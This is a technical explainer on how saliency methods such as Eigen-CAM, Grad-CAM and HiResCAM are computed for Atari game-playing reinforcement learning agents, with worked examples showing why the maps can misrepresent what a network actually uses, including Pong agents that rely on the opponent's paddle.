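# Eigen-CAM and other saliency maps as evidence of what game-playing networks have learned

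## What a saliency map of a game-playing network is

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image, meant to show which regions matter to a neural network. Researchers first drew these maps for image classifiers. In the mid-2010s they began drawing them for networks that play video games from the screen, especially Atari 2600 games. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, count about 1.7 million weights in the network that became standard for these games. Saliency maps are appealing because nobody can read a strategy directly from that many weights, while a highlighted ball in a game frame is easy to see. Eigen-CAM is one of many methods for making these maps, and it draws its heatmap from the strongest pattern in one layer's activations.

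The word "matter" is ambiguous here. A highlight on the ball may mean that the ball activates some part of the network, that the network would act differently without the ball, or that the network has learned the ball's role in the game. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

### An agent that learns from pixels

A frame of Atari Pong shows two paddles, a ball and two scores. The agent, the program that learns to play, moves the right-hand paddle, and a simple routine inside the game moves the left. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the rules. The agent has six actions, since it can stay, move up or move down, each with or without the fire button, which starts play after a reset. It gains a point when the opponent misses the ball and loses one when it misses the ball, and the first side to reach 21 wins. These points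 are the reward, which in reinforcement learning is the only signal of success, so nobody tells the agent that the small bright square is a ball or that it should hit it.

A policy is the function that turns the agent's screen input into a choice of action. In deep reinforcement learning, this function is a neural network. For each frame, it typically produces six scores, which a final step converts into probabilities. Many agents also produce a value estimate, a forecast of total future reward in which later rewards usually count for less. The estimate should rise once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, before the point appears on the scoreboard. Agents of the Deep Q-Network (DQN) type forecast a value for each action and take the action with the highest value.

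One frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so researchers usually give the network a stack of several frames. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives its standard networks the last four frames together, in black and white. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) instead uses one frame at a time and a network with a memory layer that carries information forward.

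Greydanus and colleagues shrink each frame to a grey square of 80 by 80 pixels before feeding it to their network. A convolutional layer slides a 3 by 3 grid of weights, called a filter, across the frame. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the results. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives a large number where a bright area has a dark one to its right. Each filter makes up one channel of the layer, and the grid of numbers that a channel produces for a frame is a feature map. The network has four convolutional layers with 32 channels each. Their filters move two pixels at a time, so each layer halves the width and height, from 80 to 40, 20, 10 and finally 5.

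These convolutional layers are the backbone. The layers after them form the head, which turns features into action scores or a value estimate. In this network, the head has a memory layer with 256 units and a last layer that, for Pong, outputs six action scores and one value.

Any heatmap built from the last feature maps of this backbone is coarse. It begins as a 5 by 5 grid, in which each cell depends on a patch 31 pixels wide, and software then stretches the grid over the frame. A highlighted area around the ball may therefore partly reflect whatever else is near it. The first layer also mixes all four stacked frames into every feature map, so the heatmap has no separate values for each frame, even though people usually lay it over the latest one.

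### The families of saliency method

Methods differ in what they measure and in whether they use the network's output at all.

- Input-gradient methods calculate how fast an output would change with a tiny change in each pixel, and colour the pixel by the size of that derivative.
- Perturbation methods blur or cover one region of the frame, run the network again and record how far the output moves.
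- Object masking does the same with whole objects, for example by painting a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man over with the background colour.
- Class activation maps add up the feature maps of a convolutional layer with weights; Grad-CAM takes the weights from the gradients of one chosen output, while Eigen-CAM uses the activations alone.
- Attention layers are parts of the network itself that multiply the features at each location by a computed weight, and the map is a picture of those weights.

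In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers work up to 2024, Saulières (2025) counts 32 papers that explain agents' actions with saliency maps. Fifteen use attention layers, ten use perturbation (three of these mask objects) and seven use gradients. Saulières includes Grad-CAM in the gradient group. Eigen-CAM would fit none of the three groups because it doesn't use gradients, alter pixels or add layers.

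The perturbation map of Greydanus and colleagues deserves a closer look, because it comes nearest to what most people imagine a saliency map to be. For a point (i, j) in the frame I, they blend in a blurred copy around that point to get an altered frame I′. The brightness of the point is then

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) stands for the list of action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. They repeat this for every fifth pixel, and make a second map by putting the value estimate in place of the scores. So the map records movement in the scores, which is a looser thing than a change of action. Adding 2 to all six scores would leave every probability as it was and would still give S = 12.

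### Three meanings of "attends to"

Papers on these maps often report that an agent "attends to" the ball. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. All 46 treated the salient area as a stand-in for the agent's focus. "Attends to" has at least three meanings, each from a different measurement.

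For people, "attention" usually means where the eyes point. An eye tracker can record this, and Nikulin and colleagues used a public set of such recordings from people playing Atari games.

For a network with an attention layer, the saliency map consists of that layer's attention weights. Nikulin and colleagues placed such a layer between the backbone and the rest of the network. It computes a weight for each location and scales the features there. The network uses these weights in its computation, unlike a picture made afterwards. But a large weight only amplifies the features at its location, and later layers may still make little use of them. The weights in this design also don't have to add up to one, so they aren't shares of a fixed total.

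For any other network, "attends to" can only refer to the bright part of a heatmap computed after training. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use "attention" in this sense in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method passes the network's output score backwards through the layers, divides it among the pixels, and adds up the share that falls on each object. They warn that the resulting profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses those features.

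The meanings are easiest to confuse when the measurements agree. Nikulin and colleagues found that attention weights matched human gaze better than chance. Beylier and colleagues cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues in which agents' perturbation maps became more similar to human gaze as training continued and scores improved. But moving objects on a plain background would attract a human eye and activate a convolutional filter regardless of how the person or network used the information.

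### Four claims about a bright ball

Suppose a heatmap of a trained Pong network highlights the ball. Someone who points to this could be making any of four claims.

- Activation: the region around the ball excites the layer, so that some feature maps hold large values there.
- Influence: changing the region around the ball changes the action.
- Encoding: the network represents the ball, for instance in such a way that its position is recoverable from the activations.
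- Task knowledge: the network represents the ball's role, as the thing to return and to get past the opponent, and uses this in choosing where to move.

A feature can be strongly active without affecting the network's output, because its effect also depends on the weights in the head. For example, a feature map might have the value 9 at the ball's cell and 1 everywhere else. If the head gives that map a weight of zero, a heatmap of the activations is brightest at the ball, but deleting the ball from the map doesn't change the output. The same is true of two equally active channels with weights of +0.5 and −0.5, because their contributions cancel.

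In the perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues, a strong Pong agent preparing to return an approaching ball showed high saliency on its own paddle and very little elsewhere, "not even the ball". The ball was in plain view and had the kind of contrast that edge filters respond to, although nobody reported the activations. Greydanus and colleagues attributed the result to the game's predictability. Another possible explanation is that they blurred only the current frame, and the agent's memory layer may already have held the ball's course from earlier frames. The ball could therefore have influenced the agent even though its pixels in that frame had little effect.

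Beylier and colleagues directly tested what influences play in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks. Altering the score display and the colour of the wall had no measurable effect on agents trained with any of four learning algorithms. Recolouring the bricks ruined the play of agents from two algorithms, whose maps put about 60% of the relevance on bricks. Agents whose maps put about 20% there played as before. The maps therefore agreed with the agents' behaviour, but they start from the network's output, so this agreement does not support maps based on activation alone.

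If part of the picture influences the network's output, that doesn't prove the network encodes what is shown there either, partly because the test changes more than the object. Covering the ball with a grey square removes the ball but also adds four edges, and the network may respond to the edges. Blurring is gentler, but Atrey and colleagues point out that all such pixel changes produce pictures inconsistent with how the game draws its frames, and a network's response to such pictures may mean little.

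A deeper reason comes from their experiment with Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. They reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. The agent's total reward changed in every case, usually because the agent died early, so the digits did influence play, but it remained unclear what the network represented. It might have linked a rising score with reward. It might equally have used the digits to mark its place in a memorised sequence of moves, which would require telling shapes apart but no notion of a score. The maps could not distinguish these possibilities, since the score's saliency stayed much the same under all four changes. Similarly, when a map highlights the ball in Pong, the network may be responding to a bright spot in one corner of the frame without representing a ball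 and its position.

Researchers test for encoding with a probe, a small model trained to read a fact about the game from the network's activations. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) took the positions of objects and other facts from the console's memory and trained linear probes to predict them. In Breakout, where the facts include the ball and paddle positions, probes on an untrained network with random weights reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.51. Always guessing the most common answer gave 0.17, and a network trained on the answers gave 0.94. A few random convolutions preserve much of the screen's layout, so a successful probe is evidence of task knowledge only if it clearly beats the random network's score. Even then, the head may not use the information the probe reads.

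The hardest case is Pong. Delfosse and colleagues drew maps of well-trained agents, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when they made the opponent's paddle invisible and let it keep playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The agents had probably learned a shortcut, placing their own paddle by watching the opponent's. This can work because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball up and down, and over 100,000 frames of random play the heights of its paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. Delfosse and colleagues call this problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the same suspicion about agents trained on a home-made Pong against an opponent that always tracked the ball.

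An invisible opponent is also unfamiliar to a network trained with the opponent always visible, which might explain some of the collapse. Two further findings suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Delfosse and colleagues trained another kind of agent, which chooses its moves from a list of objects and their positions, and left the opponent off the list. It learned to play both versions of the game, so the ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough information to play. And Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that performance also drops when the opponent is visible but behaves differently. In one variant, its paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the original maps mislead viewers into thinking that the agent takes account of all the relevant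 objects. The ball's pixels may well have changed the action scores a little, and its position may well have been readable from the activations, even though the agents relied on something else to predict where the ball would arrive.

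## How class activation maps are computed for an agent's actions

A class activation map is a weighted sum of one layer's feature maps. Researchers designed the method for image classifiers, which output scores for classes such as "dog". An agent's network outputs action scores or a value estimate instead, and either can easily replace the class score. The head of a typical Atari network is harder to handle because it processes the feature maps in a way that the original method doesn't allow.

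### The original CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map for classifiers with one particular kind of head. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map over all its cells. This step is global average pooling, and it turns a whole grid into one number. A single fully connected layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these numbers. If fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at cell (x, y), and wₖ is the weight that connects this feature map to the chosen class, the map is

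M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Summing M over all the cells gives the class score, apart from a constant factor and any constant the layer adds. The map therefore divides the score among the cells, so a cell with a value of 3 contributes three times as much as a cell with a value of 1.

This only works because pooling averages all the cells of a feature map equally, so one weight per map fully describes how the head uses it. Without pooling, the head can weight the same feature differently in different places, and there is no single wₖ to put into the formula.

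Zhou and colleagues took well-known classifiers, replaced their fully connected layers with pooling and a new output layer, and trained them again. In most cases this lowered classification performance by 1 to 2%. Doing the same to a game-playing agent would create a different agent that might behave differently, so its maps wouldn't explain the original one. Pooling also discards much of the information about where things are. If a feature map responds to the ball, its average is about the same whether the ball is at the top or bottom of the screen, and a Pong agent has to tell these positions apart.

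### Grad-CAM with an action in place of a class

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a pooled head by taking the weights from gradients. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, still describe Grad-CAM as the most used tool of its kind for convolutional image networks, but say it rests on heuristics without solid theoretical backing.

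1. Run the network on a frame and keep the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Choose one number y from the network's output, such as the score for moving up.
3. Calculate the derivative ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every channel k and cell (i, j). This is the rate at which y would change with a small change in that one activation.
4. Average the derivatives over the Z cells of each channel to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
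5. Add up the feature maps with these weights and replace negative results with zero: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
6. Stretch the grid to the size of the frame and colour it.

Suppose one channel responds to the ball and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to paddles and has a weight of −0.2. At a cell where their activations are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. At a cell where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, which ReLU sets to zero. The heatmap shows the ball but not the paddle.

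Grad-CAM takes one run of the network and part of one backward pass, whereas each perturbation map of Greydanus and colleagues needs about 256 altered frames, one for each point in a 16-by-16 grid. If the network has a pooled head, Grad-CAM gives the same map as the original CAM.

Any output with a derivative can serve as y. For example, the software library *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* (Gildenblat and contributors, 2021) lets users supply a function that selects the number to explain. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) uses the score of one action, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The resulting map is action-specific, meaning it can change with the action being explained. One can draw a map for an action the agent didn't take and compare it with the map for the action it took.

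Like a perturbation map, a Grad-CAM map of an action's score can highlight features that don't affect which action the agent chooses. In Pong, for example, a feature that raises all six scores equally appears in the map of every action. Setting y to the difference between two scores, such as "up" minus "down", would remove this shared part.

The same problem is likely to be worse for a DQN agent, whose outputs are Q-values, the forecasts of total reward for each action. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is about to win a point whatever it does, so all its Q-values should be high. A map of the highest Q-value may therefore mostly show why the situation is good rather than why the agent prefers one move to another. Weitkamp and colleagues note that Grad-CAM works in the same way for a value estimate, but its map can't be action-specific because a value estimate doesn't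 refer to an action.

This may partly explain why Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, saw no relation between their Grad-CAM maps and the actions their agents chose. They suggest another explanation, that combining all the feature maps obscures the few that decide the action.

Replacing negative values with zero also suits classifiers better than agents. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that regions with negative values probably belong to other classes, so a map for "dog" can leave out the cat. In a game, the negative regions may include dangers. A shark about to hit the player's submarine in Seaquest should lower the value estimate, and the more it lowers the estimate, the more likely ReLU is to remove it from the map. Computing the map for −y instead of y would make the shark visible.

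Weitkamp and colleagues replaced ReLU with ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones into the range from −1 to 0. This keeps some trace of the negative regions and prevents a blank map when every sum is negative. They chose ELU to avoid the "dying ReLU" effect, in which a unit gets stuck at zero, but that is mainly a problem during training, and drawing a heatmap involves no training.

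### What averaging loses when the head reads a flattened grid

Most work on Atari agents uses some version of the network that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists its layers. The input is a stack of four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The first convolutional layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 that move in steps of 4 pixels, the second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 that move in steps of 2 cells, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 that move 1 cell at a time. Without padding (an extra border around each layer's input), the width shrinks from 84 to 20, then 9, then 7. The backbone ends in 64 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells.

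There is no pooling after that. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) describes how the network flattens the grids into one list, feeds it to a fully connected layer of 512 units, and uses a last layer to turn their outputs into one Q-value per action. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) gives the length of the list as 3,136, which is 64 × 7 × 7. The 512-unit layer therefore has 3,136 × 512 weights, about 1.6 million of the network's 1.7 million. Each unit has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so it can respond differently to a ball at the top of the screen than to one at the bottom.

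Grad-CAM averages this difference away. Suppose a single channel has two cells, one at the top and one at the bottom, with activations (2, 2), and the head computes the score for "up" directly from them with weights (+1, −1). The derivatives equal the weights and average to 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by 0 and draws a blank map, even though the top cell raises the score by 2 and the bottom cell lowers it by 2.

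Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, this gives (2, −2), which are the true contributions. The table compares the two methods in a few other cases, before either replaces negative values with zero.

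| Activations (top, bottom) | Head weights | Score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (+1, +1) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (2, 2) | (+1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| (2, 0) | (+1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 4) | (+2, 0) | 2 | (1, 4) | (2, 0) |

The methods agree when the head weights both cells equally, as a pooled head would. In the third row, the ball at the top is the only reason to move up, but the Grad-CAM map is blank. The last row has the opposite error. The head gives the bottom cell no weight, but Grad-CAM makes it four times as bright as the cell that produced the score. A real network has 64 channels, so its map will seldom be blank, but each channel still adds the same kind of error to the sum.

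People may still prefer Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's, even though they are less accurate. Draelos and Carin showed paid workers 250 pairs of maps made from photographs. For most classes of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object than the HiResCAM one. This is a reason not to choose a method by how well its highlights fit the objects.

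Draelos and Carin prove that a HiResCAM map shows exactly what each location adds to the score if the network has one fully connected layer after its last convolution. The classic Atari network doesn't meet this condition because it has two, with a ReLU between them. Omae and Takahashi (2025) write out the derivatives through such layers in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*. Only units that are above zero for the current frame pass a gradient back, so the derivatives can change abruptly between frames.

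Suppose one of the 512 units computes max(0, a + b − 3), where a and b are the activations of two cells and both equal 2. Both derivatives are 1, so HiResCAM assigns each cell a value of 2. But setting a to zero lowers the output only from 1 to 0, because the unit switches off, and the same is true of b, so the map overstates the effect of removing either cell. The map can also miss an effect entirely. If the unit instead computes max(0, a + b − 5), it is off, both derivatives are zero and the map is blank, yet a slightly stronger signal from the ball could switch the unit on. So even HiResCAM, the better method, gives only a local account of how an Atari agent's scores depend on its feature maps.

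### Where the grid falls on the frame

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, point out that a class activation map can't be finer than the layer it comes from. In the classic Atari network, the map has 49 cells for a frame of 7,056 pixels. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* had already reported that a network with a 7 by 7 grid located objects in photographs less accurately than a version with a 14 by 14 grid. Objects in those photographs are usually large, whereas the ball in a shrunken Pong frame covers only a pixel or two.

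*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives general formulas for a cell's receptive field, the patch of the input that can affect it. In the classic Atari network, a first-layer cell covers a patch 8 pixels wide, and its neighbour's patch starts 4 pixels further on. A second-layer filter spans four of these cells, so it covers 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels, and neighbouring patches start 2 × 4 = 8 pixels apart. A third-layer filter spans three second-layer cells, so it covers 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels, and neighbouring patches again start 8 pixels apart. Horizontally adjacent cells in the final grid therefore share 28 of their 36 columns of pixels, and a ball near the middle of the frame lies within the patches of up to 25 cells.

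Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) show in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence is concentrated around the centre of the patch and falls off roughly like a bell curve. Central pixels have more influence because the filters overlap. In the Atari network, a pixel at the centre of the patch can reach the cell by 16 routes, and a pixel in the corner by only one. The map is therefore somewhat sharper than the patch's 36-pixel width suggests, provided that each cell is drawn over the centre of its patch.

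The usual way of enlarging the grid doesn't centre each cell on the patch of pixels it was computed from. The leftmost cell's patch covers the first 36 pixels, so its centre is 18 pixels from the left edge, and the centres of the other patches follow at intervals of 8 pixels. But stretching 7 cells across 84 pixels makes each cell 12 pixels wide, which puts the centre of the leftmost cell only 6 pixels from the edge.

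| Column of the grid | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True centre (pixels from the left) | 18 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 50 | 58 | 66 |
| Centre after stretching | 6 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 54 | 66 | 78 |
| Error | 12 left | 8 left | 4 left | none | 4 right | 8 right | 12 right |

The same happens from top to bottom. The middle of the map is in the right place, and everything else moves outwards, by up to 12 pixels in the outermost cells. Some resizing routines instead pin the corner cells to the corners of the frame, which increases the largest error to nearly 18 pixels.

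This is a particular problem in Pong, where the paddles stand roughly 10 pixels from the left and right edges. A ball 66 pixels from the left is still some way in front of the agent's paddle. It lies at the centre of the patches in the last column and probably activates that column most. After stretching, the highlight is centred at pixel 78, slightly behind the paddle. A viewer could easily mistake the network's response to the approaching ball for a response to the paddle.

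The error comes from the lack of padding. Many photograph classifiers pad their layers so that the grid spans the whole picture. The VGG classifier, for example, turns 224 pixels into 14 cells spaced 16 pixels apart. These span all 224 pixels, so stretching the grid does little harm. The Atari network's 7 cells are 8 pixels apart and span only 56 of the frame's 84 pixels. Enlarging the grid to 56 by 56 pixels and centering it in the frame, with an empty border of 14 pixels on each side, corrects the error.

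Both the coarseness and the error depend on the network and the layer. The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) has two convolutional layers and ends in a 9 by 9 grid, with patches 20 pixels wide and a largest error of about 5 pixels. Rosynski and colleagues mostly drew their Grad-CAM maps from the first convolutional layer, because these maps looked best for all their agents. In the classic network, this layer has a 20 by 20 grid, and stretching moves its cells by about 2 pixels at most. But each of its filters covers only 8 by 8 pixels, enough to detect an edge or a small bright square, and the output passes through two more convolutional layers before it reaches the head. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layers for this reason, and report that maps from earlier layers distinguish classes less well.

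### Stacked frames and the colour scale

The first convolutional layer mixes the four stacked frames, so every class activation map covers all of them. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* keeps only every fourth frame of the game, as is common, so the oldest and newest frames in the stack are 12 game frames apart, or about a fifth of a second.

In Breakout, Rosynski and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps from the first layer showed a trail of the ball's earlier positions. They considered this a benefit because the trail shows where the ball came from. But the map doesn't mark which part of the trail came from which frame, so the viewer has to work out the direction by comparing the trail with the ball in the displayed frame. In the 7 by 7 grid, the four positions will often merge into one patch of colour. Neither map shows whether the network uses the ball's movement or only its position. Input-gradient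 methods can at least produce a separate map for each of the four frames, since each frame has its own pixels.

The last step is to colour the map. Draelos and Carin describe the standard practice of rescaling each map to the range from 0 to 1, which discards the original size of its values. Suppose the largest value is 20 just before the ball reaches the agent's paddle, and 0.2 while the ball is travelling away. After rescaling, both frames have a spot of maximum brightness. So if the ball glows steadily throughout a video, that is not evidence that it affects the action scores equally in every frame, and in some frames it may hardly affect them at all. Brightness also can't be used to compare the maps for two actions in a single frame if each map is rescaled separately.

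Using one scale for a whole video would preserve these differences. Rosynski and colleagues tried this with guided backpropagation, a variant of the input-gradient method. The highlights flashed less and changed more smoothly than with a separate scale for each frame, and frames with weak highlights stayed weak. They thought this could help identify situations the agent had rarely met.

Optional smoothing can change the map further. Gildenblat's library has a setting that combines maps of the original image with maps of flipped and slightly brighter or darker copies, to centre the highlights better on the objects. This is reasonable for a photograph of a dog, which still shows a dog when flipped. But flipping a Pong frame puts the agent's paddle on the opponent's side, where it never appeared in training, so part of the smoothed map would describe the network's response to an unfamiliar position.

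## How Eigen-CAM works and what its formula rules out

*Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) introduced a class activation map that needs no gradients. Like Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, it combines the feature maps of one convolutional layer into a single grid, but it takes its weights from the feature maps themselves. It finds the pattern that accounts for most of the layer's activity in the current frame and maps where that pattern is strong. Muhammad and Yeasin designed it for photograph classifiers, but it runs on any network with a convolutional layer, including an Atari agent's.

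### From feature maps to a heatmap

1. Run the network on a frame and keep the feature maps of one layer. In the last convolutional layer of the classic Atari network, these are 64 grids of 7 by 7 cells.
2. Arrange them in a table O with one row for each position and one column for each channel, here 49 rows and 64 columns.
3. Factor the table as O = UΣVᵀ. This is the singular value decomposition (SVD).
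4. Multiply O by v₁, the first column of V, to get one number for each position.
5. Put the 49 numbers back into a 7 by 7 grid, stretch it to the size of the frame and colour it.

The SVD rewrites the table as a sum of simpler tables:

O = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, or component, has a spatial pattern u with one number per position, a mixture of channels v with one number per channel, and a strength σ. The components are ordered from strongest to weakest, and Eigen-CAM keeps only the first. If ten channels all respond to the paddles, one component can capture most of their activity. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* calls the first few components the "most important parts" of the matrix because their sum is the best possible approximation with that many terms.

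The columns of V are at right angles to each other, so multiplying O by v₁ removes every other component and leaves σ₁u₁. The result also has the form of the original CAM:

M(x, y) = Σₖ v₁ₖ Aₖ(x, y)

Eigen-CAM weights each channel by its contribution to the dominant activation pattern, whereas the original CAM uses the channel's effect on a class score. The SVD recalculates Eigen-CAM's weights for every frame, so a channel can have a large weight in one frame and almost none in the next, even though the network hasn't changed.

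The map shows the first component, whose share of the layer's activity is σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where the denominator is the sum of the squares of all the activations. A map with a share of 90% would be a fair summary of the layer, while one with a share of 20% would leave out most of what the layer computed. The two heatmaps could still look equally vivid, because the last step rescales the colours. People who publish Eigen-CAM heatmaps could print the share beside them, since the SVD already produces the σ values.

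### Four positions and two channels

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels. One channel responds to the background with the values (4, 4, 4, 0), and the other responds to the ball with (0, 0, 0, 3). The two channels are never active at the same position, so each forms a separate component. Eigen-CAM maps the stronger component, which is the one with the larger sum of squares. The background has 4² + 4² + 4² = 48 and the ball has 3² = 9, so the map is (4, 4, 4, 0), which accounts for 48/57, or 84%, of the total. The map omits the ball even if the head multiplies the background channel by zero and chooses every action from the ball channel alone.

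The opposite error is just as easy to produce. If the background channel has the values (1, 1, 0, 0), its sum of squares is 2, less than the ball channel's 9, so the map is (0, 0, 0, 3). This map highlights the ball even if the head gives the ball channel a weight of zero.

An object therefore appears in the map by covering many cells or exciting the layer strongly, and each activation counts by its square. If one channel had the value 1 in 48 cells of the Atari grid, a ball in the remaining cell would need an activation of about 7 in its own channel to appear in the map instead. A tiny difference in activation can also change which object the map shows. With the background at (4, 4, 4, 0), a ball activation of 6.9 (squared, 47.6) leaves the background in the map, while an activation of 7 (squared, 49) replaces it with the ball. In a video, the highlight could move from one object to another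 even though the layer's activations had barely changed.

If two objects tie exactly for the largest sum of squares, the map is not uniquely defined, because either object, or any blend of the two, is a valid first component. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.svd*, a standard SVD routine, warns that results may differ across platforms in such cases.

The second component can recover what the first leaves out. In the first example, it is (0, 0, 0, 3), the ball, with the remaining 16%. Muhammad and Yeasin show two photographs in which the first and second components highlight different objects. But components have to be at right angles to each other, even when the channel patterns that different objects produce are not. A ball and a paddle are both small bright shapes with sharp edges, so they may activate many of the same channels and end up in one component. Another component may then contrast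 them, with positive values on one and negative values on the other.

### Subtracting the channel means

Muhammad and Yeasin's formula uses the activations as they are, but widely used code first subtracts each channel's mean over all positions. One example is the projection function in AiTLAS, a software toolbox whose code is based on the library *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) also subtracts the mean, so that the components describe variation around the average. Subtracting the mean helps here because a channel that is equally active everywhere drops out instead of taking up much of the first component.

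It also changes the answer. In the first example, the background channel has a mean of 3 and the ball channel 0.75.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (ball) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background minus its mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Ball minus its mean | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Map with v₁ = (0.8, −0.6) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| Map with v₁ = (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 3.75 |

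After centring, one row is a multiple of the other, so a single component, which contrasts the background with the ball, accounts for all the variation. Reversing the signs of u₁ and v₁ together leaves their product unchanged, so the SVD doesn't determine which side of the contrast is positive, and both maps in the table are correct.

The AiTLAS code then replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest. The first map becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), which highlights the background, and the second becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), which highlights the ball. So whether the map highlights the ball depends on which sign the SVD routine happens to return, and that sign can change from one frame to the next.

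A wrong sign does much less harm without centring, because it is easy to notice. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, and the first component of a table without negative numbers has the same sign everywhere. If the routine returns the negative version, cutting the negative values leaves a blank map. According to a comment in the AiTLAS code, the activations are centred because otherwise the image "returned is negative". Multiplying that image by −1 would have solved the problem, whereas centring produces a map that looks reasonable with either sign.

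Even a single channel can produce a misleading map. If the layer contains only the ball channel (0, 0, 0, 3), the centred map is either (−0.75, −0.75, −0.75, 2.25) or its opposite. With the wrong sign, the map is bright in the three empty cells, where the layer isn't active, and dark at the ball.

Chung and Ying (2025), in *Seg-Eigen-CAM*, identify the map's sign as a fault of Eigen-CAM. They worked with networks that label every pixel of a photograph, and used a variant that weights the activations with gradients. In one scene, the map had strongly negative values on a person and weaker positive values on the background, so the usual colouring would have highlighted the background. They fix this by comparing the sizes of the most positive and most negative values, and reversing the map's sign if the negative value is larger.

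In the four-cell example, this rule always picks the ball, but that is not evidence that the ball matters. The values of a centred map add up to zero, so the side that occupies fewer cells tends to have the larger extreme, and the rule in effect selects for small regions. It makes the maps consistent, but in Pong it would often pick the ball for a reason unrelated to what the agent learned. The code in Hugging Face's *ablation layer*, a copy of another part of the same library, avoids choosing a side by taking absolute values, but viewers can then no longer tell the two sides of the contrast apart.

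### No part for the head

These calculations don't use the head. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* says Eigen-CAM has "no class discrimination" but seems to give great results. A copy of the library's Eigen-CAM code, Hugging Face's *AURA_CXR / pytorch_grad_cam /eigen_cam.py*, takes a target category as an input, as the library's other methods do, but never uses it.

So no change to the head can alter the map of a given frame. Replacing all the head's weights in a trained Pong agent with random numbers would make the agent lose nearly every point. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights and biases would make an agent that takes the highest-scoring action choose the one it had previously rated worst. In both cases, Eigen-CAM would draw the same heatmap for the same frame. A video of the altered agent would look different only because the agent would play differently and reach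 other frames.

The map can also change while the network's behaviour stays exactly the same. In the first example, multiplying the weights and bias of the filter that detects the ball by 3 changes its channel to (0, 0, 0, 9). Dividing the head's weights for this channel by 3 cancels the effect on the output, so the network gives the same action scores for every possible frame. But the ball's sum of squares is now 81, more than the background's 48, so the Eigen-CAM map highlights the ball instead of the background. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps don't change, because the derivatives shrink by the same factor as the activations grow.

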